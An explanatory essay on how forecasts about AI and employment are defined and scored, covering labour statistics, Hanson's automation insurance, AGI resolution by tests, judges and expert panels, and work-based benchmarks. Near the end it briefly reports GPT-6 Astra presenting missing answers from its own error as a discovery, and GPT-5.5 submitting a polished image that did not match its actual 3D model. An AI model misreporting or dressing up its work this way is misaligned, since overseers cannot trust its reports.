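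Using employers' own explanations would not solve the problem. One of the professional forecasters doubts that AI directly caused most of the layoffs blamed on it so far, particularly in technology companies. A firm may prefer to announce that it is adopting AI rather than admit that it hired too many people. A question could instead make exceptions for wars and other identifiable shocks, but someone would then have to estimate what employment would have been without them, which requires the kind of judgement that the statistic was supposed to replace. Some questions on Manifold openly rely on such judgement. One of them, *will ai really take over jobs someday*, requires "clear evidence" of substantial displacement in at least three major industries by the end of 2030, without specifying a figure, and stands at 87%.

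### Ageing, hours and new occupations

An ageing population can lower the employment ratio even if the share of people with jobs in each age group stays the same. Suppose 70% of adults under 65 and 20% of older people work. If older people are a fifth of adults, 60% of all adults have jobs. If they become a quarter, the ratio drops to 57.5%. A question about whether the ratio will fall by at least two points would then settle as YES because of ageing alone.

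Limiting the statistic to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of this effect. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar defines "net job losses" as a fall in this prime-age group's participation rate because of AI, though he accepts that hours or wages would be reasonable alternatives. But the restriction excludes most workers aged 22 to 25, the group in which he and his colleagues found early effects of AI in payroll data. Reporting a separate figure for each age group would avoid this trade-off. The hub partly does so by asking about new graduates.

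The hub's main question uses the number of people in work instead of the share of adults in work. That number depends on the size of the population as well as its age, so a rise in immigration could hide job losses. If the adult population grew by 4% while employment fell by 2.2%, the share in work would fall from 59.3% to about 55.8%, a relative drop of about 6%.

Counting employed people also misses reductions in working hours. Metaculus forecasters expect the average week to fall by 4%, from about 38 hours to 36.5. Combined with a 2.2% fall in the number of people in work, that would reduce total hours of paid work by about 6%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two medians, but on these figures most of the decline would come from people who still have jobs but work fewer hours. Manifold's rules deliberately exclude shorter hours, which is reasonable for a question about lost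 jobs but not for one about automation.

Reported hours may overstate how much people work. Some of the hub's forecasters expect "dark leisure", in which employees use AI to finish their work early and spend the rest of the day on something else, without telling their employer because they would gain nothing by it. One of them points out that official statistics may come to count activities as work even if they look more like leisure than most jobs do today. People who earn a living by playing games for an audience, for example, count as employed, and all their hours count as hours worked.

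Changes of job title also complicate the questions about single occupations. These questions use the Bureau's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which cover 830 occupations. The Bureau advises caution in using them to measure trends. If the categories change, Metaculus will convert the new data back to the 2025 categories. Suppose 400,000 software developers become "AI agent supervisors" and the Bureau creates a category for them. If Metaculus counts them all as developers, the occupation hasn't shrunk. But if the new category also includes 100,000 former project managers, Metaculus has to decide how many of its workers to count as developers, and the forecast then depends partly on that decision.

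Converting the categories is still better than ignoring the change, because ignoring it would record 400,000 lost jobs when nobody had lost one. But conversion can't show whether a supervisor of AI agents does the same work as a developer did in 2025. The hub has a separate question about how much the mix of occupations has changed since November 2022, with a median forecast of 12.7% for 2030. This measure can detect large movements between occupations when total employment is flat, but it can't show whether AI caused them.

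Agencies also revise published figures. The hub's median forecast for employment in 2027 is a 0% change, so a revision of 0.1%, or about 160,000 people, could turn a small gain into a small loss. Such a revision would hardly ever matter for a question about half of all jobs, but a change in the definition of U-6 might. Criteria should state which release counts and what happens if the agency changes the series or stops publishing it.

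### The labour share as a criterion

If employers halved everyone's weekly hours and pay while output stayed the same, employment would not change but labour's share of income would halve.

Labour's share of national income was 62.1% when the hub opened, and forecasters there expect it to fall by about a tenth, to 55.7%, by 2035. The table shows the effect of a one-tenth fall on that series and on the three that DiSalvo and York give for the second quarter of 2026.

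| Series | Starting level | After a fall of one tenth | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation, share of gross domestic income | 50.4% | 45.4% | Yes |
| Nonfarm business, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53% | 47.7% | Yes |
| National income, used by the hub | 62.1% | 55.9% | No |
| Share of income net of depreciation and taxes | 68.3% | 61.5% | No |

The question "Will labour's share of income fall below half?" therefore has two answers for the same change in the economy. Manifold's *Will labor's share of income decline in 2025?* avoids this because it specifies the nonfarm business series and depends only on whether that series is lower in the fourth quarter than in the first. But over such a short period, a small revision to the data could reverse the answer.

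Labour's share of income can also fall without anyone losing work. Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's income of 100. If AI adds 20 and all of it goes to the owners of capital, workers still earn 60, but their share is now 50%. For their share to halve in this way, total income would have to double. And as long as some tasks still need people, cheaper machines can raise labour's share, as in the example of a product with one human task left. The measure is useful for forecasting who gains from AI, but it is a poor substitute for a count of jobs.

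The labour share also leaves out how pay is divided among workers. If productivity rises by 27.5% and labour's share falls by a tenth, average hourly pay should rise by roughly 15%, but Metaculus forecasters expect the median wage to rise by only 3%. Either the highest earners get most of the increase, or people who answered the separate questions didn't check their answers against each other. The labour share can't show which explanation is right, because it counts a chief executive's bonus and a cleaner's wage in the same way.

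### Hanson's insurance against losing most jobs

In *robots took most jobs insurance*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using a question about job losses to protect people's livelihoods, whereas most such questions determine little more than scores, prizes or play money. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they could be left with nothing if machines suddenly took most jobs. His suggested trigger is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some agreed date.

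The insurance works by splitting an ordinary investment, such as a share in a global index fund, into two parts. The first becomes a full share if the trigger event happens by a set date, and the second becomes one if it doesn't. The other part is then worthless. Because exactly one part pays out, the two together must always cost the same as the original share, and whoever splits it takes no risk. Workers buy the first part as insurance. Investors who think the event unlikely buy the second, which costs less than a full share and will probably become one. As the date approaches, workers switch to insurance with a later date.

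If the share costs $100 and the workers' part costs $2, Hanson would read this as a 2% chance of the event. That holds only if the share would be worth the same whether or not the event happened. Suppose it would be worth ten times as much if machines did most of the work, because the owners of capital would receive most of the income. With a 2% chance, the workers' part would then be 17% of the total price (0.02 × 10, divided by 0.02 × 10 + 0.98). The price would be a poor warning signal unless people also agreed on how much automation would raise the value of shares.

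Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But at those odds, $300 buys a payout of only one year's wages. Someone who wanted twenty years of wages would have to pay about $6,000 a year, a fifth of their income. The insurance would be cheaper if the risk were lower, but the people who most need it may be unable to afford enough.

The trigger also has a gap, because participation includes people who are looking for work. If every job disappeared but a fifth of the present labour force kept looking, perhaps because their benefits required it, participation would be about 12% and the insurance would pay nothing. Using the employment-to-population ratio would fix this.

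Hanson's test also depends on speed, but deliberately, because he wants to insure against a sudden loss. To fall from 35% to 10% in under ten years, participation has to drop by an average of more than 2.5 percentage points a year. If it declined steadily from today's 61.8% and took more than about 21 years to reach 10%, there would be no payment, even though just as many people would end up without work. They would have had more time to prepare, but that might make little difference to someone who lost a job in the tenth year.

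Not having to prove that AI was responsible is an advantage here, because an unemployed worker needs the money whatever the cause, and a dispute over the cause could delay payment for years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that would hurt even insured people. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. That seems right to the extent that poverty causes the damage, but the shares would be worth little if the crisis also destroyed the companies or the law that protects shareholders.

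## Settling questions by judges, panels and consensus

Official statistics count what people and firms do, such as the hours they work and the wages they pay, so they cannot measure feasibility, which concerns what someone could do. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a task is feasible in ESPAI if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to build one.

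A working system can prove that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it's infeasible. If no laboratory has built a robot that can wire a new house, an outsider can't tell whether nobody knows how or whether the laboratories that do know are working on something more profitable. If a laboratory starts work on such a robot in January 2031 and finishes in October, the task was already feasible at the end of 2030, though nobody could have proved it then.

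The one-year limit comes from the instructions for ESPAI's 39 narrower tasks. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL set no such limit. A respondent who counts FAOL as reached while ten years of engineering remain could date it about ten years earlier than one who requires a finished machine.

Scoring such forecasts requires an observable proxy for feasibility. Question writers have used test scores, public consensus, the verdict of one person or a small council, and expert votes.

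### A fixed set of tests

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires one system to pass several tests. *Forecasting AGI*, a review of forecasts from February 2025, describes three of them. The system must average at least 90% on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject. It must also solve at least 90% of the programming problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt, and have robotic skills. Forecasters' median date at the time was around mid-2030, with quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039.

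A slightly easier list comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them for four months in 2022. It included questions from many fields, APPS, a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify the machine, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which the system had to learn in at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Metaculus forecasters gave 2040 for their harder list at about the same time. The XPT groups gave later dates for easier tests, so the tests can't explain the difference and the forecasters must have disagreed about AI.

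Fixed tests leave little to argue about once the scores are known. They also make changes in the forecast easier to interpret. Metaculus's median moved from 2040 to 2030 in a little over two years, and little of that change should be due to a looser idea of what counts as "general".

The tests can still give the wrong answer in either direction. A system could pass them all and be unable to do a remote worker's job, which involves weeks of loosely defined work. Or AI could do every office job, but the question would stay open because robots were still clumsy.

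The result also depends on what AI companies choose to do. Some XPT forecasters doubted that a laboratory with a very capable system would bother to test it on Montezuma's Revenge. *Forecasting AGI* found that most of the best models of early 2025 had no published score on MMLU or APPS. In a Turing test, a judge could ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon and recognize even a highly intelligent chatbot if it refused in its usual polite phrases.

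Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has a different problem. One of its tests is the SAT, an American university admission exam, and the system must have fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Companies rarely reveal what their training data contains, so a system could get full marks without anyone being able to confirm that it had passed.

### Media and historical consensus

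*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), another Metaculus question, is about how long superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI. To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to match the best humans of 2021 at any task people could do then, including sport, cookery and psychotherapy, or be able to learn to do so within a week. It may design other machines to do the work. Nobody is going to test a system on all of these tasks, so "widespread media and historical consensus" determines when such an AI has arrived.

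In 2024 the median forecast was 42 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from 12 to 142 months, and forecasters on casens's question gave an 11% chance of a wait of more than fifty years. By late October 2025 the median had fallen to 32.6 months. Forecasters then expected weakly general AI in September 2027. Adding the two medians gives June 2030, which is only a rough date because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. June 2030 is about 17 years before ESPAI's date for HLMI, even though matching the best human at everything is at least as hard as beating an unspecified "human worker". The absence of a cost limit might explain a little of the gap. Metaculus forecasters probably also expect faster progress than AI researchers did in 2023.

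The reference to 2021 fixes the tasks, but not how willing people are to call a machine superintelligent. If journalists get used to each new ability, they may keep raising the standard and not apply the word to a system that would have amazed people in 2021. They could also apply it too early, if a company's advertising persuades them.

The first AGI can also be recognised late. For Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, forecasters estimate how long before the public learned of the system historians will decide it came online. In 2024 the median among 60 forecasters was about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, with a 17% chance of more than 10,000 hours (about 14 months). This covers only the time before the public knows about the system, and arguments over whether a well-known system counts as AGI could last much longer.

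Such a delay matters to anyone betting on the outcome. *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* offered a bet that would pay the other person $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if the superintelligence question settled unambiguously by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person would pay the same amount. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2028, spread evenly over the four years, would break even on average if consensus formed immediately. If consensus takes a year to form, a system that arrives in 2028 comes too late, so the chance of winning falls to 37.5% and the average loss is $2,500.

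A commenter raised another problem. The question counts months from the arrival of weakly general AI, so a dispute about that date could make the result ambiguous, in which case nobody would pay anything, even if everyone agreed that superintelligence existed.

A question can also ask whether there will be a consensus that something has happened. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 45% of respondents thought it likely that there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it unlikely. Some of the 49% may have expected AGI by 2040 but thought scientists would still disagree about whether it had been achieved.

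### The verdict of one person

The XPT also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which is easy to check by asking him. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The table gives the median answers that Hadshar reports.

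| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI by 2070, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI specialists among them | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

All three groups gave a higher probability to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists than to AGI existing by 2070. These forecasts are inconsistent if he would affirm it only once it exists and uses the same definition as the forecasters. They may have expected him to use a weaker definition or to be mistaken. The groups also differed in size, with only five AI specialists answering the question about Bostrom and 23 answering the direct question about AGI. Forecasters answered the direct question without rewards or group discussion, so they may have thought about it less.

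Rewarding the best forecasters could not wait until 2100, so for long-range questions the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but the scores won't show an error that the whole group shares.

When one person settles a question, forecasters must partly predict that person's opinions. One XPT team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as an obstacle alongside the difficulty of creating AGI. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then also needs a rule for replacing him.

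A resolution council is a small group appointed by the question's writers to give its best estimate of the answer. It can outlast its members, and it can settle questions about quantities that no agency measures, such as the share of working hours people spend overseeing AI, or the number of years between AI automating 15% and 60% of the work people did in 2023. But it needs members willing to do the research decades later, and on questions about feasibility they may have no more information than the forecasters they are judging. The result also depends on who is appointed. In a close case, a five-member council will decide differently if three members, rather than two, think that a robot which needs occasional help counts as automation.

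Some judges have a stake in the answer. In February 2025, traders on Kalshi gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and traders on Polymarket gave 27%. Manifold traders gave only a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year. An announcement is easy to verify, but *Forecasting AGI* suggests that OpenAI might make one as marketing. OpenAI also had a contractual interest, since Microsoft would reportedly lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. For that purpose, the two companies had reportedly agreed on a definition based on $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with whether AI can do people's work.

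Forecasters who grade themselves have a stake as well. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Benaich seems to grade strictly. He requires every condition of a prediction to be met, and he counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so he could honestly grade it either way in a year's time.

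### A vote that may never take place

A panel of experts keeps one judge's peculiarities from deciding a question. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, participants gave the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the definition based on non-physical work. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 80%. Their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

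The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI without mentioning the condition, and Lee's summary also leaves it out. The unconditional probability for a year is the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8.

| By the year | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

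So the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

This calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's answers. An expert who gave a 40% chance of a majority vote before 2100 has no unconditional 50% date before then, while an expert who gave 100% has the same date with or without the condition. The institute could calculate each expert's unconditional date and take the median, which might differ from 2057 by some years.

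LEAP began in 2025 as a three-year project, so nobody knows who would be on a panel voting in 2057, or whether anyone would organise the vote. Forecasters have to imagine what such a panel would decide. Its members would also have to compare machines with how professionals performed in 2025, which few of them would remember well.

The size of the required majority also affects the date. If the share of panellists who think AGI exists grew by five percentage points a year, requiring two thirds instead of half would delay the result by more than three years. A panel dominated by AI company staff might reach a majority sooner than one dominated by economists, even if both had the same evidence.

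The experts' dates may be too late. In the same survey, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. But a forecaster can underestimate progress in software and still be right that some other office job will delay LEAP's milestone for decades.

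### A share of votes is not a probability

An earlier LEAP question used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that also appear in the survey of economists. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

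In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share is different from a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal set out the argument in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose Ida gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose it, because people will disagree about what counts. The share she should expect is

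0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

Reporting her answer as a 27% chance of rapid progress would nearly triple her actual estimate. Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it, and few people would work that out during a long survey. Under squared error, which LEAP used, her best answer is 27%, the average of the possible results. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

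The calculation can also run backwards. If a forecaster expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and a share b otherwise, an answer of s implies a probability of

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this to an answer of 23%, treating it as one person's and ignoring the difference between slow and moderate progress.

| Panellists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panellists choosing it otherwise | Implied probability of rapid progress |
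|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The institute's original wording was therefore right only if forecasters expected a unanimous and correct panel, or if the errors happened to cancel out.

Respondents may not have answered the question as written, either. The question and its scenario descriptions took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. It is impossible to tell from the answers how many others simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, but if many did, the first report may have been closer to their beliefs than the corrected one.

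The institute changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a forecaster who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what the others will choose. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't undermine the rest of the report.

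Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the *slow* scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, while some LEAP participants thought in 2025 that AI already had them. People who disagree this much about what AI can already do can't be expected to vote the same way in 2030, so forecasters had good reason to expect a divided panel.

titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and separately for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. Researchers could then report the first answer and score the second. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI goes halfway. It asks for the probability of a majority, so nobody has to convert a share of votes, but it doesn't ask for the probability of AGI itself. An answer of 80% could come from someone who is 89% sure of AGI before 2100 but expects the panel to miss it one time in ten. It could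 also come from someone who gives AGI only a 60% chance, is sure that the panel would recognise it, and thinks that without it there is still an even chance of a majority voting yes by mistake.

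## Benchmarks built from paid work

Exams and Atari games have little in common with most jobs. Since 2025, AI researchers have also built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) from paid work. They choose a sample of work, have an AI system do it and compare the results with a human's. They then treat the share of successes as the share of work that AI could take over. This inference depends on how well the sample represents that work, and it holds only if an employer could use the results counted as successes.

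### 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work from 358 people. After adding a few dozen projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the finished product. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is for floor plans and bathroom designs based on a scanned plan of a flat. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

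The researchers left out physical work, teamwork, anything that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work whose success can only be judged later, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out teamwork and tutoring probably makes the score too high as an estimate for all remote work, leaving out writing makes it too low, and the score doesn't show which effect is larger.

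Three trained evaluators compare the AI's product with the human professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product. In the first round, they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison and agreed 94% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues expect less agreement as AI mistakes become harder to spot.

The headline figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as that of the freelancer who originally did it. Another freelancer would presumably score below 100% too. The rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), but those six made up only 1.2% of the total price. The rate also doesn't account for cost, so a project counts even if the AI costs more than the freelancer did.

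### From six projects to 99

The table shows the highest automation rates. They come from *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard of Scale AI, which co-developed the index, and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
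| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from more favourable test conditions. At launch, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, with a limit of $30. The July tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which is more than some of the projects originally cost. A second AI agent also criticised each product and sent it back for revision.

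The budgets and tools used in 2026 are closer to what a company would give an AI for a serious commission, so the 2026 scores are probably better estimates of what AI can do. They are less useful for measuring how quickly the models themselves improved, because nobody has published scores for the 2025 systems with the same budgets and tools.

Even in July, the work could look better than it was. For the bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. An evaluator has to open the model to notice the mismatch. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%, and Opus 4.8's from 8.3% to 18.8%. The AI judge ranked the systems well but greatly overestimated the best ones.

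### 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, started from occupations instead of projects. The researchers selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, they chose about five occupations with the highest total pay, considering only those in which at least 60% of O\*NET tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the published scores come from 220 of these.

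Up to 40% of the tasks in an occupation covered by GDPval can be non-digital, and the benchmark includes none of those. It also leaves out work that requires talking to other people, confidential personal data, specialised company software, or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The instructions contain everything the AI needs to know, whereas workers often have to find out what a manager wants. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

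The graders are professionals from the same occupation. They compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which, and spend more than an hour on each comparison. Two graders agree only 71% of the time, so an individual verdict depends partly on the grader's preferences.

GDPval's headline percentage is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the AI's work as good as the expert's or better. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. If there were no ties, a score of 50% would mean that AI matches the expert, because two equally good experts would each win half the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, 50% would mean that AI fails half the projects. But GDPval counts ties in the AI's favour, so a system that wins 20% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 50% also scores 50%, although the expert wins more than twice as often.

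Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of this work as bad or worse, including about 3% of it that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about six in ten comparisons, so nearly 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic. An employer might reject a system for those failures alone, however often it beat the expert on other tasks.

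### Why parity changed so little

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, but AI's measured effects on the economy remained small. Slow adoption is one likely reason. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that the choice of benchmark tasks is another. Researchers want tests that they can run quickly and often, so they choose "clean" tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, while much real work is messier.

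*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty to distinguish new AI systems from older ones rather than to match what an employer requires, and AI companies sometimes train their systems for particular benchmarks.

GDPval's own figures suggest a further reason, which is the time people spend checking. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks, and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt. Suppose the expert reviews every attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the AI's version is worse. If the AI's version is good enough with probability w, and the AI's own working time is negligible, the expected time in minutes is

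109 + (1 − w) × 404

At w = 50%, this comes to 311 minutes, a saving of 23%. If w is below 27%, the expert would be faster without AI. Even if the AI never failed, an expert who kept checking its work would save only 73% of the time. So AI at parity with experts may still be far from full automation, saving less than a quarter of the labour if someone has to check everything. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because experts can often correct a draft instead of starting again.

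Epoch AI's alternative is to test AI on tasks that people actually do at work, and to count a task as done only if they would use the result. Its researcher Anson Ho tried this on three of his own tasks in early 2026:

- Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The AI's version worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
- Write a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of comments, he would still have preferred to start again.
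- Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. One agent got stuck on copying and pasting, and another invented the footnotes.

Ho gave AI an even chance of handling the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff did, the staff would mainly contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Such remaining tasks are hard to foresee before AI has taken over the others, which is a good reason to distrust a forecast that reduces a job to a few tasks.

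Hong and colleagues turned the experiment into a regular test with five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A person would still have had to fix or redo every task, so this didn't amount to automating 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the AI models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in the next round either.

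These tests are realistic, but they cover only one small research organisation, whose staff chose the tasks and judge the results. Epoch AI also removed a task, making simple charts, once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test useful for spotting new progress, but it also makes AI look further from doing the whole job than it is.

### Workers grade 6,648 tasks

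The broadest of these studies is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, whose July 2026 version covers almost the whole range of US occupations. The researchers first had GPT-4 select the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 63%. They have results for 6,648 so far. For each task, GPT-5 wrote one or more concrete examples that included all the necessary information and that a model could complete in text.

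Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, which were at most 700 words long. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five answers to each example, without being told that AI had written them. On a scale from 1 to 9, a 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Of more than 60,000 grades, 60% were at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% were 9.

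The study's main curve shows how success depends on the time T, in minutes, that a person would need. For a grade of at least 7, it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T))

The table gives the values of this curve and of the two for higher grades.

| Time a person needs | Usable without edits | At least as good as an average worker | Better than an average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% |
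| 100 minutes | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 45% | 24% |

The success rate falls by only six or seven percentage points when a task takes ten times as long. METR found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, with a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. At METR's slope, a system that succeeded on 68% of ten-minute tasks would succeed on 42% of 100-minute tasks and 20% of 1,000-minute tasks.

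How steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer affects how automation would arrive. If it falls steeply, a modest improvement takes AI from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, and the people who do them get little warning. If the curve is flat, AI improves at almost everything together, but more gradually. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with project length, whereas GDPval scores do fall for longer tasks, so length alone is a poor guide to what AI can do.

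If progress continues at the same rate, the researchers expect AI to produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast.

The 60% is an average over models released across two years, but even the newest ones date from the same period as the systems that completed at most 2.5% of the freelance projects. The success rates differ because a 700-word answer with all the facts supplied is much easier to produce than an animated film or a set of building plans. The study's highest success rate for any group of occupations, 69%, is for installation, maintenance and repair. This means that AI can do some of the writing and planning that repairers do, not that it can repair boilers.

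### Ten steps in a row

Whether researchers grade parts of a job or the whole can completely change the score. Suppose an AI system needs ten steps to produce a set of building plans, and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plans, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This system would score 95% on a benchmark that graded individual steps and 60% on one that graded whole plans. Each step would have to succeed 99.5% of the time for the plans to succeed 95% of the time.

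The result also depends on whether anyone catches the errors. If a second agent corrected half of them, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the plans 78% of the time. The agent that criticised the work in the July tests could therefore have raised the scores considerably without any improvement in the underlying model.

With a hundred such steps and no corrections, the chance of success would be 0.6%. The workers' grades don't show a drop anywhere near this large for longer tasks. Perhaps the parts of long tasks depend on each other less than the calculation assumes, or AI corrects some of its own mistakes. The 700-word limit may also have excluded the tasks with the longest chains of steps. A job that lasts for months, in which an early mistake can spoil later work, could still be much harder than the flat curve suggests.

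### What a perfect score would cover

If AI completed all 240 freelance projects, how much human work could it do? Mazeika and colleagues give no estimate of the share of all work that such projects represent, but a generous assumption gives a rough ceiling. In Korinek and colleagues' model, "cognitive" occupations cover about 62% of US workers. Suppose that Upwork's 64 categories represent all of this work and are equally large. The 23 categories in the index would then represent

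23/64 × 62% ≈ 22%

of all work. A perfect score would leave the other 78% untested, and 41.3% would correspond to about 9% of all work. The real share is probably much lower, since the 62% includes managers, teachers and doctors, and few of them do work that a client could order as a finished project.

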